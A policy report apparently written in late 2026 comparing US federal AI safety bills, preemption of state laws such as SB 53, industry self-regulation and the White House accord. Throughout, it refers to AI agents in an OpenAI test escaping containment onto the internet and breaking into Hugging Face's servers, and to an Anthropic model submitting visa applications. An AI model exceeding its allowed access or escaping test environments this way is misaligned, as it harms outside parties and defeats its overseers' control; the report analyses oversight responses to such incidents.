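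The Lieu–Moran bill would probably have covered OpenAI because of the models it was selling. Lieu's office said the bill "addresses the problems" caused by the break-in, which the office, like OpenAI at first, attributed to GPT-5.6 Sol. That claim is doubtful because the bill has an exception for structured testing. ExploitGym was a structured test, and OpenAI could have argued that everything the agents did in July was part of it.

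The department could have answered that the test ended, for legal purposes, when the agents broke into another company. The bill requires red-teaming to happen in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the exception also covers "other structured testing", a term the bill does not define. Congress could fix this by limiting the exception to conduct that stays inside the test environment.

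The department would have had a better case over the events of May, which began with an agent in a training run, because training a model is not obviously the same as testing it. If the 15-day reporting period had started on 26 May, when some staff knew that agents had reached the internet, OpenAI would have had to report by 10 June, and the department could then have ordered it to suspend the agents a month before the attack. If the period had started with the alert on 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, when agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems.

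Without a report, an order would have come too late, because officials would not have known which company to stop until OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. After that, the department might have sped up the full halt, which OpenAI completed by 25 July. The department could also have kept the prototype off until it was satisfied with OpenAI's repairs, since its orders have no fixed end date.

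Sanders's bill might have prevented the break-in by stopping OpenAI from developing the prototype behind most of the attack, if the bill's pause had started early enough and had covered that model. The pause would also have halted work on other advanced models, including those that had caused no trouble. Without the pause, the bill's ban on superintelligence would have been less certain to apply. The prototype might have met the bill's broad first definition of superintelligence, but nothing in the attack showed that it could disempower humanity.

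The bill's provision on dangerous capabilities fits the case more closely, because the new agency would supervise the removal of abilities such as "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks". However, a model uses the same skills to break into practice targets and real companies. OpenAI could have tried to train its agents to attack only practice targets, but removing the skills would also have made the model less useful for finding and fixing software weaknesses.

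## Whether a federal law should override state AI laws

While Congress debated kill switches and bans, several states passed their own laws on frontier models. A new federal law could preempt (override) those laws or leave them in place. Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, predicted in March 2026 that preemption would be among the hardest issues for Congress to settle, NPR reported.

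### Floors, ceilings and freezes

Under the Constitution, valid federal law is supreme, so a state law gives way when a company cannot obey both. Congress can also write a clause that specifies how much room the states keep:

- **A floor** is a minimum that states may exceed. The federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, and California requires more than twice that.
- **A ceiling** stops states from going further than the federal rule. Federal meat inspection law works this way, and in 2012 the Supreme Court struck down stricter Californian rules for slaughterhouses that received pigs unable to walk.
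- **A freeze**, or moratorium, stops states from enforcing or passing certain laws for a set time. In 1998 Congress barred new state taxes on internet access for three years. It kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016.

Suppose Congress gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. California could still require a report within 24 hours if the federal law were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, points out that a moratorium can suspend state laws without a federal standard to replace them, so it would suspend California's deadline even if Congress had set none.

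### What the states had passed

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill that would have required a kill switch. Developers of frontier models must disclose their safety practices, and those with yearly revenue above $500 million must give more detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Report Rules* (2025). Developers must also report safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law protects workers who raise concerns.

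New York's RAISE Act similarly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Developers have until January 2027 to comply, according to the technology site Tech Jacks Solutions. Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026.

On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon's resignation, Newsom signed two more bills, both about outside checks on AI. Under SB 813, a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. These organisations may charge the companies they assess, but the fee may not depend on the result. The bill text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly allows developers not to hire one. But they have an incentive to, because if someone sues over harm from the system, a court may consider an audit under the state's standards as evidence.

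The other bill, AB 1405, covers the auditors. The same agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date auditors must register before selling or conducting certain AI audits, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters. People will also be able to report misconduct by a registered auditor.

SB 813's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to act (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). But neither new law required developers to undergo safety audits, and the legislature would have to act again to require them.

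### What the federal proposals would have displaced

Two of the September proposals, the Frontier Act and the Senate draft by Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz, are known to have included an override of state AI laws. The table compares them with two earlier attempts.

| Proposal | State rules it would displace | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Almost all state and local rules on AI | Ten years |
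| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Laws that specifically regulate how developers build a model before deployment | Three years, unless Congress renewed it |
| Frontier Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | No end date |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Laws on certain AI risks, according to two Senate aides | Not reported |

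When Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the June draft, they made its override of state AI laws much narrower but permanent. In mid-September, however, Roll Call still described the override as lasting three years.

The June draft would have blocked a state law requiring developers to keep agents off the internet during hacking tests because, according to DLA Piper, the draft defined development as anything a developer does or directs before deployment. The Frontier Act's clause is narrower. It covers disclosures, audits and reports, so a state could apparently dictate how a company runs its tests but not require the company to publish a description of them. A state could probably also require a kill switch.

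The Senate draft's effect on state laws is harder to judge. If its override covered only the biological and nuclear threats that Cruz mentioned, states could still legislate on cyberattacks by AI agents. If it covered every catastrophic risk, it could displace most of what California, New York and Illinois had passed.

### SB 53 under the Frontier Act

The sponsors' summary, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the override is aimed at.

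| Duty in SB 53 | What would happen to it | Federal replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a safety plan | Lapse | Similar duty for large developers |
| Publish a report on each new frontier model | Lapse | Similar duty |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Lapse | Summaries go to the Commerce Department |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Lapse | Report to Commerce within 72 hours |
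| Follow the published safety plan | Unclear | Similar duty, which some state attorneys general could enforce |
| Refrain from punishing employees who report serious dangers | Probably remain | None |

It is unclear whether the federal override would remove California's requirement to follow a plan. The override covers the disclosure of safety practices, and following a plan is not disclosure. But if California could no longer require a plan, there might be no plan for it to enforce.

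The protection for employees matters more, because the Frontier Act has none of its own. Preserving California's would help protect many of the people who build frontier models, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, but it would not help employees in states without such a law.

Under the Frontier Act, some companies would no longer have to publish a plan. California requires one from a frontier developer with yearly revenue of $600 million. If that developer had spent less than $1 billion on AI over three years, the Act would not require a plan, and California could no longer require one either.

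The wording could also lead to a lawsuit. The House text bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in these areas. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not new because they were in force before the federal law. The sponsors' summary and the word "enforce" suggest that the bill would still block those duties, but Congress could settle the question by deleting "new".

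Four kinds of state law would remain in force: laws that apply generally and do not target AI developers, rules on how people and businesses use AI, protections for children, and rules on the state's own use of AI. The scope of the exemption for general laws is uncertain. The Institute for Law & AI found little agreement among experts on what "generally applicable" means, although it thinks a court would probably not apply the term to SB 53, which singles out AI companies.

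SB 813 and AB 1405 would probably survive the federal override, which concerns duties on developers, because they place duties on a state agency, verifiers and auditors. However, California could never make SB 813's voluntary scheme compulsory for catastrophic risk. California would lose little by this unless the federal system worked badly, because the federal bill would make the largest developers hire a verifier.

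#### A gap in time and an overbroad clause

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) raised two drafting problems in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. One is that the override would take effect at once, but ARI expects the federal market for verifiers to take years to develop. Even the simpler federal duty to publish a safety plan would not begin until a year after enactment, and during that year California could not enforce its own duty to publish. Congress could easily fix this by delaying the override until the federal duties began.

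ARI also warned that the clause might override state laws that protect patients and consumers from ordinary AI harms. The text supports this concern. Its parts on disclosure and auditing mention catastrophic risk, but the part on incident reports covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and the clause defines a developer as anyone who builds or owns an AI model. If a state required the maker of a small medical chatbot to report dangerous advice to health officials, the maker could argue that the federal law overrides this requirement, even though the company is far too small to have any duties under the federal law. A court might reject the argument because that part's heading refers to "frontier AI", but the heading offers only weak protection for the state law.

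#### The Hugging Face break-in

SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but its duty to report critical safety incidents fits the case poorly. A loss of control counts as one only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and nobody did. The Frontier Act drops that condition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the June draft had also changed the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident.

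For this incident, the federal bill would have replaced a weaker reporting rule with a stronger one. A federal floor would have done the same and let California add to it. For example, the state might have required OpenAI to explain how its agents got onto the internet, which the federal bill would not require. Even under the ceiling, California could probably have required OpenAI to warn Hugging Face directly, because the bill's part on incidents covers only reports to government bodies.

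### The argument for one national rule

Cammack argued that companies could not have "a framework for 50 different states and really survive." Steve Scalise of Louisiana, one of the House Republican leaders, supported broad bans on state AI regulation. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had told a House subcommittee in September 2025 that the country needed a national framework to win the competition over AI.

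Supporters of preemption argue that a developer trains one model and sells it everywhere, so it cannot sensibly build a separate version for each state. This is largely true of frontier models. It also meets one of the conditions that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) drew from the history of preemption: the industry should form a national market, in which the savings from scale outweigh the benefits of local choice.

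The argument also depends on state laws differing enough to be a real burden, and this part is much weaker. Three states had major safety laws for frontier developers, and those laws were similar. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft included many of these laws' provisions, and the Frontier Act's duty to publish and follow a safety plan is close to California's. A company with billions of dollars in revenue can afford to send similar reports to three states. Small firms might struggle with many different state rules on chatbots or hiring software, but the Frontier Act would leave most of those rules in place.

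Adam Kovacevich, who heads Chamber of Progress, a centre-left technology industry group, told NPR that "a creep of blue state laws" was producing a muddled national standard by default. He has a point about who decides, because if a company follows California's rules everywhere for simplicity, people in Texas live under rules made by legislators they did not elect. But that company would in practice be following only the strictest framework, which weakens Cammack's claim about 50 frameworks.

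Finally, overriding state laws without setting national standards would reduce the regulation developers face rather than make it more uniform. Kovacevich himself said there was "little energy being spent on actually writing those standards" before the midterms.

### The argument for leaving room for the states

Daniel Cochrane of the conservative Institute for Family Studies argued that Congress had "fiddled" under the influence of technology lobbyists while states, including Republican ones such as Texas, Florida and Utah, were "leading the charge to hold these companies accountable". His argument also holds for frontier models, although the states that acted on those were Democratic. Congress had passed no safety requirements for frontier developers by the time it left for the elections.

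That record justifies letting states act while Congress does nothing, but it does not by itself justify letting them continue after Congress passes a strong law. Opponents of preemption would also have to argue that the federal law will be too weak, or will become too weak as the technology changes.

Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, relied on the first version. She opposed a light-touch approach, and opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. On 15 September she told the Senate that the country needed strong federal standards with "independent testing and real safeguards". The optional government audits in the Senate draft might have partly met her objection.

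Newsom took a similar position when he signed SB 53. According to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025), he wrote that if Congress adopted standards that matched or exceeded California's, the state would need to align its law with them so that businesses did not face duplicate rules. The Frontier Act meets that condition on most points. Its reporting deadline is shorter than California's, and it adds compulsory verifiers and emergency orders. It does not match California's protections for employees, though the state could probably keep those.

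The objection about future risks is stronger. ARI's president, Brad Carson, objected that the override had no end date and would permanently restrict what states can do. If an unforeseen danger called for a new kind of disclosure, a state could normally respond within months, but under the Frontier Act it would have to wait for Congress. A federal minimum that states could exceed would avoid this problem. So would an end date, although developers would face the same uncertainty again a few years later.

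The history that the Carnegie Endowment describes gives some support to waiting. It suggests that the best time to preempt state laws is after conflicting ones start to multiply but before they become entrenched. In September 2026, the number of state frontier laws was growing, but they did not yet conflict much. The Carnegie Endowment also found that Congress has often responded quickly when states went too far, which makes it less urgent to stop them in advance.

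### Failed attempts and divided parties

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. It would have stopped states and cities from enforcing virtually any rule on AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Hung (2026) examines ambiguities in which systems it covered. Republicans used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, but the Byrd rule bars such bills from including provisions extraneous to the budget, according to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium.

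In November 2025, congressional Republicans tried to add a provision overriding state AI laws to the annual defence bill, but Congress passed the bill without it. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress to override them.

The June 2026 draft proposed a different compromise, in which states would lose some power for three years and developers would accept federal safety duties. It came from three Democrats and three Republicans, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it.

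Preemption divides Republicans because many of them want less regulation and also want states to govern themselves. Scalise and the Trump administration put the national market first, while Cochrane and Republicans who favour states' rights did not want Washington to cancel laws their own states had passed. Democrats were divided too. In the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters of California praised the Frontier Act for replacing a "fifty-state patchwork". Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited Trahan's work as an example of his party's work on AI. But Roll Call reported that the override made the bill unpopular with some Democrats and some safety advocates.

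ARI had welcomed the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill and the Lieu–Moran shutdown bill, but it asked for "critical changes" to the Frontier Act, partly because of preemption. The Frontier Act is in many ways the most developed of the three bills, and its sponsors needed the support of groups like ARI.

Removing the override of state laws would have left the sponsors with a bill containing mostly what the White House disliked. The White House wanted the override and was sceptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). But keeping the override risked losing Democrats, and outside a budget bill the sponsors would need 60 votes in a Senate where Republicans held 53 seats.

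## The case for leaving safety to the companies

President Trump wanted federal law to override state AI rules but did not want Congress to pass strict rules in their place. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, also thought companies could look after safety themselves. Between them, they argued in mid-September that the danger was exaggerated, that the government already had enough power, that regulation would help China, and that companies could slow down if they wanted to. Other Republicans wanted the industry to help shape any rules, which suggests another argument, that Congress does not yet understand AI well enough to regulate it.

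### Whether the danger is exaggerated

In his "hoax" post of 14 September, Trump compared the idea of AI destroying humanity to his two impeachments. He also asked, in the post that Solender linked, when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The next day Johnson said the industry's warnings that AI could wipe out humanity were overstated, Roll Call reported.

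A more careful version of this argument would start with the fact that the break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody and OpenAI eventually stopped its agents. A catastrophe would require much more capable agents, and people would have to fail to stop them for much longer. Nobody knows how likely that is, and a law based on a mistaken forecast would still cost money and delay useful products.

This is a good reason to doubt confident predictions of extinction, but a much weaker reason to reject the bills, since most of them don't depend on such predictions. The Frontier Act, for example, sets its threshold for a catastrophe far below extinction.

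Trump's question about bankruptcy also weakens his argument, because people who ask for rules that would ruin them are unlikely to be inventing the danger for profit. A company that asks for rules it can easily afford deserves more suspicion. The testing and reporting that OpenAI proposed in September would not have bankrupted it and might have reassured investors.

A person can take the warnings seriously and still oppose immediate legislation. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to write the first rules.

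### Whether existing law is enough

Trump wrote on 14 September, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" He added that the only guardrails AI needed were a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

The government has considerable power over AI companies. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and people harmed by a careless company can sue it. AI companies also have a strong reason to avoid accidents they would have to pay for, because they have a lot to lose. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a value above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking funding at a value of about $1.4 trillion.

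That incentive works best for harm a company can afford to pay for, such as damage to Hugging Face's servers. It is weaker for a catastrophe, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $1.4 trillion has a one in 100 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $14 billion. Even if courts worked perfectly, a company that cared only about profit would spend far too little on prevention. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it is a standard argument for safety rules that apply before an accident.

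Existing powers are also of little use when officials do not know that something has gone wrong. In October the administration's new AI task force told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. The task force would have had less reason to ask for these reports if existing law had already given officials the information they needed.

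A strong president is not a dependable substitute for law either, because companies cannot plan around one person's judgement and the next president may decide differently.

### Whether regulation would help China

Trump wrote on 14 September that President Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do "absolutely nothing" to stand in the way of AI. He also complained that Google wanted to build a large plant in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. Johnson told CNN on 13 September that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and said two days later that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose our edge to China".

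If American companies stop and Chinese companies do not, the most capable models may eventually come from China. The United States would then have less influence over how the world uses them, and might have weaker defences against cyberattacks. That is a serious objection to Sanders's pause, but requiring companies to report a break-in within 72 hours is unlikely to make the United States lose its technological lead. The Google example concerns building permits, so it has little to do with testing models for dangerous abilities.

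In the same remarks, Johnson also said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should." But a voluntary slowdown by every leading American developer would give Chinese companies the same chance to catch up as a compulsory one. Johnson could reply that companies can end a voluntary slowdown quickly if China gets close, whereas Congress might take years to repeal a law. That is a fair objection to a permanent ban, but Congress could give a pause an end date.

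With an agreement, the United States and China could both lose less by slowing down. Trump rejected calls for such cooperation around the time of the September accord, despite progress at a summit with Xi, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

### Whether companies can slow down by themselves

"They can self-police, they can self-regulate," Johnson said on 15 September, just after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had agreed that the industry should train its next models more slowly. Any company is free to slow down, and one well ahead of its rivals might be able to do so without losing its lead.

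Critics usually reply that competition makes this irrational for a company acting alone. The table shows each company's results in a two-company example, where higher numbers are better.

| | B slows down | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A slows down | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Two competing AI companies would be better off if both slowed down than if both raced. But each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and good intentions at the top of each company may not be enough to escape it, because investors and employees can move to the faster company.

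The numbers depend on how dangerous the executives think the race is. If A believed that racing alone could also end in disaster, it might rate that result 2 instead of 4. A would then slow down if it were sure that B would too. The problem would be trust, which public commitments with outside checks might solve without a law. This is probably the best case for self-regulation, but it requires companies to make specific promises about their pace and let others verify them.

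Altman relieved some of the pressure on OpenAI. He said in late September that the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", Basu reported. At the same time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who would also expect a return.

#### The antitrust problem

A definite promise between competitors to delay better products could violate the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported.

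Public statements alone look like weak evidence of an agreement. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors does not by itself show an agreement, and saying that the industry should slow down is different from promising to do so. A real pact would supply the missing evidence, and the companies could not count on safety as a defence. In 1978 the Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that it could ban competitive bidding because low prices led to dangerous buildings.

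Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work does not need to wait for one. Both could be right, because companies can usually share test methods or warn each other about a security flaw without much legal risk, but an agreement on how fast to develop models is much riskier.

The president cannot remove the antitrust risk of a joint slowdown on his own. The Justice Department could decline to prosecute, but customers could still sue and collect three times their losses. In a 1940 case about oil prices, the Supreme Court held that approval by federal officials would not have protected the companies, because Congress had not authorised it. A secure exemption for a joint slowdown would therefore need an act of Congress. The version of self-regulation most likely to work might also need one, which is a problem for people who support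 self-regulation as an alternative to legislation.

### Whether Congress knows enough, and Tillis's plan

The drafting problems in several of the bills suggest that Congress had more to learn. People who build models would probably have caught some of these problems, such as S. 2938's very broad definition of losing control.

But the companies do not fully understand their systems either, as OpenAI's failed repair in July showed. They also control much of the information that legislators lack, as Hawley and Casar found when they questioned OpenAI. Even if Congress knows too little to regulate AI models well now, it could start by requiring companies to report incidents, which would help it write better rules later.

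Tillis told reporters that the industry needed "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate itself and what it would need to impose consequences on companies that broke the rules. Congress could then write some of those rules into law.

Tillis's plan resembles a system the securities industry already has. Most American brokerage firms must belong to FINRA, a private body that writes rules for its members and can fine or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. This lets experts write detailed rules, but FINRA has power over firms only because federal law requires them to join. Tillis's plan would need a similar law to bind a developer that refused to take part. He gave the industry no deadline, so companies that disliked the likely rules could delay them.

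Democrats did not want to wait. Cantwell urged senators to "stop with saying the industry can do what it wants". A group of House Democrats accepted that people could disagree about how to regulate AI but wrote, "We cannot disagree about the imperative for Congress to act", according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

### The private framework and the public accord

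The administration had already set up a voluntary review system through an executive order in June. Developers could give national security agencies early access to their models most capable of hacking, with a 30-day review window. The order gave the government no power to approve or block a release, as Tech Times reported in *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

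On 4 August the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to clear up confusion about how the government would treat frontier models. The meeting ended with a new voluntary framework, which the administration kept private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. There may be good reasons to keep the details of a hacking test secret, but hiding the general rules is harder to justify, because companies outside the meeting cannot follow rules they have not seen, and the public cannot tell whether anyone is following them.

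The second agreement was public. On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Trump posted it online with the signatures. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and he ordered federal agencies to use it the same day. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

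The accord has four layers of "controls and auditing". It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's task force.

| What a company should have under the accord | Deadline agreed in December |
| --- | --- |
| Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment | Announce a plan and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
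| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees this work and receives the reports | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The first layer covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also calls on companies to prevent their models from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways" (The News International, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*, 2026). The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. According to Mascellino, the accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, which is close to what Tillis had proposed.

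None of the four layers limits how fast a company develops its models. Amodei, who had called for a slower pace two weeks earlier, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

#### If a company breaks its promise

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. It creates no new legal duties, so a company could ignore it without facing a fine or having to stop selling its models.

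The FTC could also treat it as deception if a company falsely told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls. Investors could sue over a similar claim in a share prospectus. The administration could create problems for a company that embarrassed the president, though companies would find it hard to predict what would provoke him.

A company is more likely to keep the promise in a way that achieves little. It would set its own minimum standards and choose its own auditor. Desai points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit a model, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then assesses them. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter requirements, but financial auditing had the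 problem she describes. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year in an accounting scandal.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. The law requires listed companies to have internal controls and an independent audit committee, much as the accord does for AI safety. But the accord lacks the law's rules that make it hard to cheat. The law bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and it created a board to inspect auditors. Executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison.

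### What the accord had produced by early December

Trump announced the task force, which he named the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the FTC's chairman helps lead it. Its first action was the instruction to report rogue behaviour. A State Department spokesman said a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, which prompted the instruction.

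According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". They did not specify a penalty. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, was to build a system for companies to report hacks and other problems early. Clayton and the national cyber director were to run a working group on the accord.

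On 15 October the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account cited by Stan.

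The December deadlines are the most concrete result so far. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. That is reasonable, because anyone can now check whether a company has hired an auditor on time. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The promise about the board is even weaker, since companies only "will aim" to have a committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

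### The accord and the Hugging Face break-in

As written, the accord fits the Hugging Face break-in better than several of the bills do. It covers models during training, so OpenAI could not have excluded its prototype just because the company had no plans to release it. The accord's line about hacking describes almost exactly what the agents did.

However, OpenAI already had some of the first layer, and its staff let the run continue despite the alert on 27 June. A separate team assigned to check such decisions might have stopped the run. An outside auditor might have found the agents' route to the internet if OpenAI had asked for an audit of its test environment.

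The board committee might have helped most. On 29 September, the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu. Directors who received reports straight from the safety teams could have overruled those executives, but only if they were willing to delay the company's work. If they had let it continue, OpenAI would not have broken the accord or any federal safety law written for frontier developers.

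## Why none of the bills could pass before the recess

Trump and six executives could conclude the White House accord in one day. A law needs the agreement of many more people, some of whom can block it on their own.

### From committee to the president's desk

A committee chair decides whether a bill gets a hearing and a markup, the meeting where members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. The majority party's leaders then decide whether the chamber votes on it. In the House, a simple majority can pass a bill once the Speaker schedules it. Members can force a vote if 218 of them sign a petition, but only after the bill has spent 30 legislative days in committee. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the Frontier Act on 23 July, shortly before the August recess, so it had probably not been in committee long enough for a petition to force a vote.

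Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Solender noted. With 53 seats, Republicans needed at least seven senators from the other side to pass a bill, while Democrats would have needed at least 13 Republicans to pass one of theirs. A few opponents can also occupy the Senate for about a week, even when they are certain to lose. The Senate may have to vote to end debate twice, once on taking up the bill and once on passing it. A day must pass between the request for each vote and the vote itself, and up to 30 hours of further debate can follow.

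Both chambers then have to pass the same text. The president can sign it or veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

A less contentious bill from the Senate Commerce Committee gives an idea of the usual pace. According to the legislative record on Legilist (2026), the bill reached the committee on 6 October 2025, and the committee approved it 15 days later. Cruz, the chairman, formally reported it to the Senate in February 2026. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 29 April, almost seven months after its introduction, and the House still had to agree to the Senate's text.

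None of the AI bills had got as far as a committee's approval when Congress left:

| Proposal | Furthest point before the elections |
| --- | --- |
| Frontier Act | House Energy and Commerce Committee |
| Lieu–Moran shutdown bill | Introduced in the House in July |
| S. 2938 (Hawley–Blumenthal) | Senate Commerce Committee, since September 2025 |
| Senate draft by Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz | No published text |
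| Kennedy's kill switch bill | Request for unanimous consent, blocked by Paul on 16 September |
| AI Safety Board bill (Warner) | Request for unanimous consent, blocked by Cruz on 29 September |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Text released on 23 September |

In late August, before the September warnings, Subramanyam called for a markup of the Frontier Act the following month and for new language on containing AI systems, in response to the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). That language could have filled the bill's gap on isolating agents during tests, but the bill was still in committee when the House recessed.

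### The days that were left

CBS News reported on 14 September that the House would leave at the end of that week and not return until early November. The Senate remained until the end of the month. Neither chamber normally votes every weekday, so the number of weekdays left is an upper limit on the time available.

| Starting point | Weekdays left in the House, to 17 September | Weekdays left in the Senate, to 30 September |
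| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 September, when Coxon resigned | 8 | 17 |
| 14 September, the first weekday after Amodei's essay | 4 | 13 |
| 17 September, the morning after Kennedy's request | 1 | 10 |

Solender said the House recess would last six weeks, while Mark (2026), in *AI kill switch bill is dead*, wrote on 17 September that the House was leaving that day for seven. The election on 3 November was 47 days later, two days short of seven weeks, so the difference is mostly rounding.

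House Republicans had already set aside most of September for other work. On 2 September, six days before Coxon resigned, Wu (2026) reported in *House Republicans may stick around — but not for AI work* that any action would probably be limited to must-pass bills, chiefly the annual defence bill. Congress also normally has to settle government funding in September for the financial year that starts on 1 October. Mike Simpson, an Idaho Republican, said that AI data centres deserved a debate but doubted that the House could manage one before the end of the year.

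A group of House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. He had the power to keep the House in session, but he had already signalled that it would not act on AI before leaving. Democrats had also failed to get quick action from him over the summer. On 10 August Rep. Greg Casar led 18 members in asking for immediate open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies, according to his office's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026). Johnson met several of those executives seven weeks later, at a White House lunch rather than a hearing.

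Members would have had time to hold a markup if they had stayed in Washington, but Johnson would not have been willing to put any of the bills to a vote. The request to stay still helped Democrats because it put his refusal on the record just before an election.

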